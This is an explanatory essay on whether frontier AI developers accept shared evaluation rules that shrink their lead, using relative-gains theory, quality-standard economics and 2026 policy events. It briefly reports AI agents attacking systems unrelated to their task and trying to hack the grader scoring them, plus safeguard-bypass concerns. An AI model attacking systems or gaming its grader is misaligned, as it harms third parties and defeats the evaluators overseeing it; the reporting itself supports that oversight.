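# Whether AI Developers Accept Common Evaluation Rules That Erode Their Competitive Advantage

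## What are common evaluation rules, and what do AI developers compete for?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the term usually refers to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build large models. All seven have published policies on how they handle the most serious dangers of their models. During 2026 several of them began to negotiate stricter rules with one another and with governments. A common evaluation rule is a voluntary or legal requirement that competing developers test models, or act on the results, in the same way. A developer's lead is the time, in weeks or months, by which its best model is ahead of another developer's. A common evaluation rule can shrink the lead of whoever is ahead and still leave every developer better off.

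### What an evaluation tests, and who runs it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Tests of dangerous capabilities are the most developed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. The most common worries are that models will help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research. To test for help with biological weapons, a developer may have biologists write questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or run a trial to see how much the model helps novices.

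Behavioural tests examine what a model does with its abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. A capability test would show that the agents could do this, but only a behavioural test might show that they would. Finally, safeguard tests check the barriers around the model, including whether a user can talk it out of a refusal and whether a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

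A test can make a dangerous model look harmless if the testers don't try hard enough to draw out its capabilities. In seven of the twelve policies, developers commit to testing that avoids this. Developers also define their risk thresholds differently. In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI measured a model's help to a novice weapon-maker against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind measured added harm against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold was "significantly" helping people with a basic technical background. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, and an outsider comparing two companies' results would learn little about which model was safer.

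Developers do much of this testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so they are the main judges of their own models. Outside testers such as METR do some of it, as does the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports doubts within the industry about the center's expertise and funding. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for classified benchmarks, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

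### Kinds of common rule, from loose to tight

The loosest rule requires developers to publish a safety policy. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write one, post it on their websites and comply with it. Developers still choose their own thresholds, so they mainly lose the freedom to break their own promises quietly. Much of the law's effect depends on how officials apply it, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

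The next rule is a duty to run agreed tests and disclose the results. Existing texts establish this duty only in part. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, but each company sets its own tiers. In the United States, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. Business Standard notes that the accord names no single testing method or common auditor. The signatories agreed to keep meeting to work out standards.

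Under the accord, each company works with an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether its controls function. A stricter version is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Embedded evaluators see how a company trains its models, so they can catch things that someone testing only the finished product would miss. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for rivals. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* recounts.

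None of this has to delay a product, but a duty to wait for a review before release does, and developers measure a lead in time. The US government set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in 2026 but did not publish the text. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates asked the president to publish it.

A duty to withhold a model that fails an evaluation is stricter still. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison state conditions for stopping a release, and eight state conditions for stopping development, but each company decides for itself whether those conditions are met. A common rule would base the decision on a shared threshold or give it to an outside body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a release. It also reports that Washington twice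 restricted or delayed access to new models in the summer of 2026, improvising each time.

The strictest rule is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. It is more than an evaluation rule, because it can bind a developer whose model has passed every test. It matters here because the negotiators of 2026 linked pacing to evaluation. In an essay, Amodei proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress as a single step, with embedded evaluators to verify both. Talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on a joint standards body gained momentum after that essay, according to ETV Bharat. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's planned launch. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put testing, auditing, "speed limits" and pacing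 into one outline for legislation. So a developer considering shared tests also has to consider what those tests might later trigger.

This ordering ranks rules by how much they constrain conduct, not by their legal force. California can enforce its mild duty to publish, while a company's far more demanding promise to withhold a model may not be legally binding.

### What the developers compete for

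AI developers compete most obviously for customers, and nearly as much for capital. Outlook India reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing at about the time its chief executive was calling for a slower race, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Much of the industry's money goes on computing power, which developers need to train models and serve them to customers. They have to commit to that spending before they know what the models will earn. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh discussed with Amodei whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power.

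Competition for staff is a little different because a reputation for safety can be an asset. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals suddenly became interested in the practice once candidates told them so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If the effect is real, a common rule requiring the practice would take away the advantage it gives the company with the best reputation.

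Developers also compete for AI that speeds up the next round of AI research, which may change the nature of the other things they compete for. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that AI models had come to write most of the code at major AI companies. By September he thought that AI's growing ability to build its successors had become the main driver of progress. A lead in research tools might widen by itself because the better model helps build the next one, whereas a lead in customers can stay the same for a year. The strength of this feedback is uncertain, but it affects how much each kind of rule would set a developer back. A developer that must delay a release can still use the unreleased model in its own research, unless the rule covers internal use. A limit on the pace of development would remove that benefit.

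### Absolute and relative gains

Suppose that without a common rule, developer A is worth 10 and developer B is worth 6, in arbitrary units. Then both accept a shared set of tests. Hospitals and banks that had distrusted AI start buying it from both, and some customers who used to pay extra for A's reputation decide that B's test results are good enough. A is now worth 11 and B is worth 9.

| | Without the rule | With the rule | Absolute gain |
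|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Developer B | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| A's lead | 4 | 2 | |

A party's absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with no agreement, and here both parties' absolute gains are positive. Its relative gain is how much the agreement changes its position compared with its rivals. A's relative gain is minus 2 because its lead, measured here in value rather than months, falls from 4 to 2.

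If the 11 includes everything A will ever get, an owner who cares only about money should sign, because 11 is more than 10 whatever B gets. Refusing makes sense if A values being first for its own sake, or if the 11 leaves something out. The most likely omission is future losses, since a stronger B may win the next round, and that round may come soon if AI speeds up AI research.

Political scientists have argued for decades about this choice as countries face it. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, held that more optimistic theorists had misunderstood how the absence of a world government affects states' willingness to cooperate. In a passage quoted in Lieshout (1992), *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco says that a state will reject an arrangement, leave it or limit its part in it if its partners gain relatively more, even if its own absolute gains would be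 large. Lieshout objects that Grieco neglects the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will gladly join an ally that gains more from the alliance. The same objection applies to A and B. The 10 should be what A can expect without a rule, which may be less than A is worth today. A developer that fears a serious accident at a careless rival should use a smaller number, which makes the 11 look better. Scholars still dispute how often fear of a rival's gain prevents an agreement, and Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) did not agree on an answer in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*.

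### Fear of cheating and dislike of the terms

A leader that refuses to sign may have either of two complaints. One is that the others will cheat. B could accept the rule and then skip the expensive tests, or train its model on the test questions, while A pays to comply in full. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better if both comply than if neither does, but does best by breaking the rule while the other keeps it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) explains that an agreement can survive this dilemma when the parties care about the future, detect breaches quickly, gain little from a breach and lose a lot if the deal collapses. Embedded evaluators address the need to detect breaches quickly.

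They don't address the other complaint, about how the gains are divided. Even if everyone knows B is honest, A's lead still falls from 4 to 2. A different division would help. If B paid A 1 out of its gain, perhaps as a licence fee, A would be worth 12 and B 8, and the lead would be back at 4. Fearon argues that relative gains block a deal only when the parties cannot arrange a division that preserves the balance between them and the party that gains more cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength later.

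He separates this from ordinary haggling, in which A would accept 11 but holds out for 12. The leader refuses to sign in both cases, but changing the offer would distinguish the two. If A were offered 12 and B 10, a haggler would be happy with the extra 1, while a developer that cares about its lead would see that the gap is still 2.

The two complaints also affect each other. In Fearon's model, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the party that gets less from it has less to lose by breaking it. In the example that party is A, the leader, which may therefore be more likely to break the deal. A rule that everyone expects to last is easier to enforce but harder to agree on, because the parties will live with its terms for years and have reason to fight over them. Parties that expect nobody to keep a rule have no reason to fight over its wording, so a company's quick signature on a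 vague voluntary text is weak evidence that it would accept a binding one.

A and B may be companies or states, and the difference matters most when one side cheats. The US government can punish an American developer that breaks the rules, but the United States and China have no government above them to do the same. States also measure their gains against rival states rather than rival companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

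## What does a testing rule cost, and which developers lose most?

Developers A and B gave up nothing to comply with their shared tests. Real developers have to delay releases, use staff and computing power, disclose information to outsiders, and risk having a release refused. The same rule can harm some companies far more than others. A delay hurts most when a rival is a few weeks behind and doesn't have to wait too. A big testing bill hardly matters to a rich leader but could put a small company out of business.

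### What developers pay

Two American plans from 2026 include up to 30 days of early access to models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that developers give a standards body their models for review up to 30 days before release. The executive order of 2 June asks for up to 30 days of government access before a developer shows a model to its other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

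Even without a common rule, some developers already wait about half as long as a 30-day review would take. KrASIA reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, then held back the public release for about two weeks to do more security checks. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A 30-day review that overlapped with those 13 days would have added 17 days to the wait. The June order puts its review before the partner stage, so the two periods would run one after the other. Anthropic chose to delay its next model by six weeks, well over 30 days (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

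The cost of the tests themselves is harder to estimate. Computing power for a single test can be cheap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had GLM-5.3 break into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per version. That figure doesn't include paying the people who designed the test and checked the results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think such people are the scarcest resource after access to the models. Hassabis wants "substantial" funding for his standards body, mostly from industry, but names no sum.

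Governments pay for some testing, but the amounts differ widely. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI had still completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. By then Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it early access to their models, so a similar common rule would add less work for them than for a company with no such arrangement.

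A developer can measure the loss from disclosure in days, though it has no obvious price. If a leak lets a rival copy a training method three weeks sooner, the leader's advantage shrinks by three weeks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They write that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. The leader has the most to lose from a leak, but it may also benefit from the faults that outside testers find. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Fixing those before release is presumably cheaper than fixing them after an attack.

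A developer would lose most if it could not release a model at all, and Anthropic came close to that in the summer of 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Epoch AI, and three days later announced that the US government had told it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic blocked both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), so the suspension lasted 19 days. It came weeks after the company's stock market filing, and Fortune (2026) put the company's latest valuation above $900 billion. In the same month, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow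 its next model's release* (2026), the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer.

Two interventions are too few to estimate how often a developer should expect one. If a review carried a 10% chance of a further 90-day hold, for example, that would add nine days of expected delay to the review itself.

These cases also change how having a common rule compares with having none. Officials stopped Fable and Mythos when no common rule was in force. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with influence over the president, in which the government's own test results seem to have mattered little. The unpublished framework that followed hasn't removed the uncertainty, since Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covers. A developer considering an agreed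 test should therefore compare the risk of failing it with the risk of an improvised ban. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after its suspension, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to set up dedicated research teams for the purpose. Anthropic was under heavy pressure, but its promise still suggests that it preferred regular testing to another unexpected suspension.

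The same risk is more severe for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could switch Fable off, add safeguards and switch it on again, but a company that has published its weights can't do that. As The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, no developer can enforce a safeguard on a copy it doesn't control. If a common rule tested whether safeguards hold up in users' hands, these developers might have no way to pass.

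### Thirty days against current leads

If only the leader waits, it loses 30 days of its lead, which is a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. Leads at the top are short. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed in first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A model that would have led for seven weeks leads for 19 days if it waits 30 days and the next leader doesn't.

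Index scores can also be converted into days. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little over one point every 30 days. In October, Mantell and Stewart listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 points and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Google's three-point gap therefore equalled about 78 days of average progress. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied, so either would have fallen behind if it had waited alone. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above October's joint leaders, or about 130 days of average progress. These conversions are rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Fable 5, which scores 161, runs from 158 to 169, far wider than most of these gaps.

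There is a more direct measure for open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day that no better open-weight model appeared. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi matched, by 30 days, and no other closed model had reached that score in the meantime, the gap at Kimi's release would have been 34 days.

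In cybersecurity the gap is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, found that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so this lead seems to be shrinking without any rule. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

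| Lead | Size | Share lost if only the leader waits 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay at the top of Epoch AI's index | about 7 weeks | 61% |
| Closed models over Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its release | 64 days | 47% |
| October's leaders over Gemini 4 Argon | about 78 days | 38% |
| Closed models over Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December | 93 days | 32% |
| Closed models over Amazon Ergo, 3 December | 177 days | 17% |
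| Closed over open-weight models in cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months | 14–16% |
| American over Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 14% |

If everyone waits 30 days, every figure in the last column falls to zero. The new lead equals the old lead minus the difference between the two waits, so a leader that waits 30 days while its rival waits 10 loses 20 days. This can happen under a rule that looks even-handed, because "up to 30 days" lets reviewers spend longer on the most capable model, which they know least about.

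A 30-day review delays each release by 30 days but shortens a developer's public lead by 30 days only once, because the developer can train the next model while reviewers examine the current one. The lead would keep shrinking only if the delays reduced revenue or useful customer feedback enough to slow development. The developer's actual lead may also be longer than its public one, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

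Even if every developer has to wait, each one's revenue from its new model starts 30 days later, and customers go without the model in the meantime. The wait also preserves a developer's lead only over rivals that are subject to it. The Hassabis proposal would exempt models below a capability threshold but could cover those above it whatever their country of origin. Whether Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would have to wait depends on where the threshold lies and whether the company wants to sell in the United States. If it doesn't have to wait, American developers would lose a third of their December lead over Kimi even though they all obey the same rule.

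### Why a mild standard can hurt the better product

Waiting takes away a leading developer's head start, and a minimum standard can also take away its lead in quality, even if it already meets the standard. Such a standard sets a level of safety or quality below which no product may be sold. Economists have worked out how it affects two competing firms.

In these models, two firms selling identical products end up in a price war. To avoid one, they choose different levels of quality, one for demanding customers and the other for customers who want something cheap. A standard set slightly above the cheaper product's quality forces that firm to improve. The products become more alike, so customers switch between them more readily, and the high-quality firm has to accept a smaller margin or spend money on moving further upmarket to restore the difference. Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards,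 Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) covers firms that pay for quality up front, as with research. Claude Crampes and Abraham Hollander's *Duopoly and Quality Standards* (1995) covers firms whose quality costs rise with every unit they sell. In both cases a mild standard lowers the high-quality firm's profit and can raise the low-quality firm's.

A small example shows the size of the effect when firms pay for quality on every unit. Suppose 1,000 customers each buy one product, and the values they place on a unit of quality are spread evenly between $2 and $3. A product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to supply. Without a standard, the follower chooses a quality of 1.75 and the leader 3.25, and each makes a margin of 75 cents on 500 customers, or $375. If a standard requires a quality of at least 2, the follower moves up to 2, and the leader's best reply is to move up to 3.33. The leader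 then makes 59 cents on 444 customers, so its profit falls to $263. The follower makes 74 cents on 556 customers, so its profit rises to $412.

The follower gains only because the leader moves away. If the leader had stayed at 3.25, the follower would have earned $367, less than it did before the standard. Moving raises the leader's profit by less than a dollar and the follower's by $45.

That gain almost disappears when firms pay for quality up front. Suppose 100 potential customers value a unit of quality at between $0 and $1 and may choose not to buy, and a firm pays q²/2 dollars once to reach quality q, however much it sells. The follower then gains from a standard only if the standard is less than 1% above the quality the follower would have chosen anyway, and any stricter standard hurts both firms.

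The result also changes when firms compete on quantity, where they choose how much to supply and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. Tommaso Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard then lowers the combined welfare of firms and customers. Both firms lose profit. The follower no longer gains when the leader moves upmarket, because a better leading product now reduces the follower's revenue.

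| How firms compete and pay for quality | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| On price, paying per unit | $375 → $263 | $375 → $412 |
| On price, paying up front | $244 → $233 | $15.30 → $15.00 |
| On quantity, paying up front | $195 → $177 | $27.30 → $26.80 |

In each row, the standard is about 14% above the level the follower would choose itself, and amounts can be compared only within a row. The leader loses money in all three rows, while the follower gains in some cases but not all. The leader's advantage over the follower shrinks every time, so a leader that cares about relative gains would dislike the standard even where the follower also loses money.

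AI has features of every row of the table. Developers pay for training and testing up front, but a filter that screens each request for dangerous content adds to the cost of every answer. Because developers commit to computing power in advance, quantity competition describes the market fairly well when that power is short. At the cheaper end of the market, though, price competition is fierce. R&D World reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent and charged about $0.87 for a million output tokens (small pieces of text), when OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.5 cost $30. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the average price of a token fell by 83% between January and November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper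 models rather than price cuts.

The models also assume that customers care about the quality that the standard covers. An evaluation rule sets a minimum for safety, not capability, so the "leader" in the example is the developer with the safest product, which may not be the one with the most capable. The capability gap between closed and open-weight models has already narrowed. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 and the open-weight Llama 2 at 39.9 on one set of tests. By December 2024 the equivalent scores, on newer tests, were 95.5 for GPT-4o and 94.1 for DeepSeek V3. The two groups still differ in safety, at least in the one comparison that The Next Web describes. The nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve harmful ends, and the model refused none of them. If customers pay extra for safeguards,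 a common minimum would weaken one of the remaining reasons to buy the more expensive product.

### Why a costly standard can help the leader

A different theory predicts that large companies will welcome expensive rules. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed that a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals charge more or sell less, which raises the market price, and the firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Salop and Scheffman thought this could be more attractive than selling at a loss to drive rivals out, because it brings profits sooner and works even if the rivals survive.

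Fixed compliance costs fit the theory well. Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on testing, and one with $200 million would spend 10%. These figures are invented, but any cost that doesn't depend on sales would take up 100 times as large a share of the smaller developer's revenue. The charge of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep small ones out, is based on this difference.

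A fixed testing bill doesn't change what it costs a rival to answer the next request, so it gives that rival no direct reason to raise its prices. It helps the large company mainly if the small one gives up, never enters the market or deliberately stays below the threshold. An exemption like the one Hassabis proposed would spare most start-ups. A company whose model is just good enough to count as frontier but whose revenue is still small would then lose most. That could be a new American developer or, if the rule covered foreign models, a Chinese one.

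The theory applies to AI only if the tests are expensive relative to a follower's revenue and the follower can't avoid them. Neither condition is certain. A million-dollar test suite would be trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. Developers could also share the cost of the tools, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, which would help small companies most. A follower that publishes its weights abroad may never submit to the tests, in which case the rule raises only the leader's costs.

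The two theories can be reconciled because they describe standards of different difficulty. The leader loses if the follower can afford to pass, because the follower's product becomes more like its own. The leader gains if the cost of passing drives the follower out of the market or keeps it out. A leader that cares only about profit should therefore dislike an easy test and prefer a hard one that only it can pass. So a leading company's support for strict standards is poor evidence that it is willing to give up an advantage.

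### Do customers pay for tested safety?

Developers would recover some of the cost if customers preferred models that had passed. Nguyen and colleagues think a well-designed regulator could give American models a badge of quality in foreign markets, though they add that few people would have a reason to honour an industry stamp.

Sales figures give only limited support to the claim that developers with stronger safeguards lose customers to those with weaker ones. According to UA.News, Chinese developers supplied 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the latest week measured by early December 2026, against 19% for American ones. Many of those tokens presumably came from models with weaker safeguards. But OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers, who can switch models easily and watch prices closely. Among the wider public, American models still had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.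 Neither figure separates the effect of safeguards from other reasons for choosing a model. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, while American apps are familiar and run on the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price. That combination would win many customers even if both models were equally safe.

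Investors haven't obviously punished weak safeguards either. Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between their January listing and late June, which KrASIA links to GLM-5.2 performing close to American models in coding and agent tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but it came out only in mid-June, so investors may not have known this when they bought the shares.

Some large customers do reject products on security grounds. The US Commerce Department and Navy have blocked DeepSeek on government devices, and several states restrict it too, as R&D World reports. They object mostly to the supplier being Chinese, and a good test result might not overcome that. Anthropic, by contrast, lost a government customer because of a safety restriction. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to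 Tom's Hardware. Ordinary users can also object to safety restrictions. When Fable 5 came back in July with stronger safeguards, some complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted routine coding.

The evidence that tested safety wins customers is currently weak, but the idea is largely untried because buyers have had few comparable results. Better evidence would come from comparing sales of the same model, at the same price, before and after it received a recognised certificate, or from hospitals and banks that had to choose between a certified model and an uncertified one of similar ability.

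How a common rule reports results would affect who benefits. A published score lets the safest developer show customers a difference they couldn't see before, and charge for it. A pass-or-fail result gives the same certificate to a developer that barely qualified and one that far exceeded the standard. If customers care about safety, the safest developer should therefore prefer scores, and the others should prefer pass-or-fail. If customers don't care, the safest developer still gains under either version, because its rivals must now pay for precautions that only it was paying for before.

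## When does concern about a rival's gain block an agreement?

A leader that loses ground under a common rule has a reason to refuse it, but some leaders sign anyway. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1980s how much that reason matters. Neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), assumed that states care mainly about their own gains. If so, the main obstacle to an agreement is cheating, which international institutions can reduce by making breaches easier to spot and by damaging the reputation of a state that breaks its word.

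Realists replied that even an honest partner can be dangerous. No world government protects states from their neighbours, so each state has to provide for its own security, and a partner that grows faster may become a stronger enemy. An Open University course uses this argument to explain why China or the United States might give up some economic growth because it cares more about its position relative to the other, or turn down a gain in trade because it fears for its security.

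### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco turned the realist argument into a formula. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* he wrote that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". He then gave the value of an agreement to a state as:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state's utility from an agreement is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. The gap lowers U if the partner gains more and raises it if the state does. Grieco held that k is above zero even between allies.

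In the earlier example, A gains 1 and B gains 3, so for A, U = 1 − 2k. A refuses if k is more than 0.5. B accepts whatever its k is, because the gap is in its favor.

A party can care that its rival gains more and still accept a deal. The formula implies that A will accept as long as B gains less than 1 + 1/k times as much as A does. That limit is three times A's gain if k is 0.5, twice if k is 1, and eleven times if k is 0.1. Lieshout noticed that this doesn't fit Grieco's own description, in which a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60. If k is 0.7, U is 0.5 and the state accepts. Lieshout counts this against the formula. For companies, though, the formula seems more believable than Grieco's description, since few boards would turn down a billion dollars because a rival would get slightly more.

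Lieshout also complains that Grieco neglects the status quo, and accounting for it changes the numbers considerably. Suppose A expects that without the rule an accident somewhere in the industry will cost both companies a fifth of their value. The starting points are then 8 and 4.8 instead of 10 and 6. A now gains 3 from the rule and B gains 4.2, so A refuses only if k is above 2.5. A leader that cares a great deal about its lead can therefore still accept the rule if it fears accidents.

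A payment from B can also make the agreement acceptable to A. A licence fee of 1 restores A's old lead, so it is enough however large k is. If k is 1, A accepts a little more than a third of a unit. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's work, reports that subsidies helped bring Ireland and Italy into the European Monetary System, an exchange-rate arrangement built around the German mark. AI developers may find it harder to compensate each other, because cash doesn't restore three weeks of lead unless A can quickly turn it into computing power or staff.

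### How many rivals there are, and how many of them gain

When there are only two parties, a deal that benefits one more than the other leaves the other behind its only rival. Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about a rival's gain weakens as the number of parties grows, because a state that makes a deal with one partner may fall behind that partner but pull ahead of everyone else.

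Suppose that A makes its deal with B alone, that its other rivals gain nothing, and that A compares itself with the average rival. If A has four rivals, including B, their average gain is 3/4 = 0.75, less than A's gain of 1. Setting W to 0.75 in the formula gives U = 1 + 0.25k. A therefore accepts the deal whatever its k, and values it more the more it cares about its position.

| A's rivals | Average rival's gain | Value of the deal to A | A refuses if |
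|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 3 | 1 − 2k | k is above 0.5 |
| B and one other | 1.5 | 1 − 0.5k | k is above 2 |
| B and two others | 1 | 1 | never |
| B and three others | 0.75 | 1 + 0.25k | never |

Snidal's own model has many equal states that deal with one another in pairs. Each state gives a weight of 1 − r to its own gain and a weight of r to its gain compared with the others' average. A state with r = 0 cares only about what it gets, and one with r = 1 only about its position. If there are n states, a deal that brings a state V and its partner W is worth V − rW/(n − 1). The partner's gain counts for less as n rises because the partner is only one of n − 1 rivals. With two states and r = 1, the deal between A and B is worth 1 − 3 = −2 to A. With five states it is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so even a state that cared about nothing but position would accept. (Grieco's k and Snidal's r measure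 the same thing on different scales: a k of 0.5 is the same as an r of one third.)

A common evaluation rule differs because all the rivals sign it. If each of the four gains 3, the average is 3, U is 1 − 2k again, and A refuses at the same k as when B was its only rival. Deals in pairs also let A gain more than once. If A made a separate deal with each of its four rivals and gained 1 from each, it would gain 4 in total while each rival gained 3, whereas a common rule would give A only 1.

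Snidal's argument applies better to a small group that sets up a rule for itself, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed doing in 2026. Suppose A and B sign and three other developers don't. Each outsider has four rivals, whose average gain is 1 (A gains 1, B gains 3 and the other two gain nothing). The outsider itself gains nothing, so its U is −k and it considers itself worse off. If joining brings it a benefit, the same concern about position that makes a leader hesitate gives the outsider a reason to sign.

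The average is also the wrong comparison for a developer that worries mostly about one competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, tied on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, probably watched each other more closely than they watched Amazon. In the example where only B gains, A's concern disappears only if B accounts for a third or less of A's worry about competitors. If B accounts for 80%, W is 2.4 and A refuses at any k above 0.71.

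Countries face the same difficulty. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) predicted that relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, partly because the world would have several great powers with shifting alliances. A state that gave up trade to hold back one of them could not be sure of being safer. The strongest AI models, however, come from two countries, the United States and China. An American government that focuses on China in its thinking about AI is therefore close to the situation in the top row of the table.

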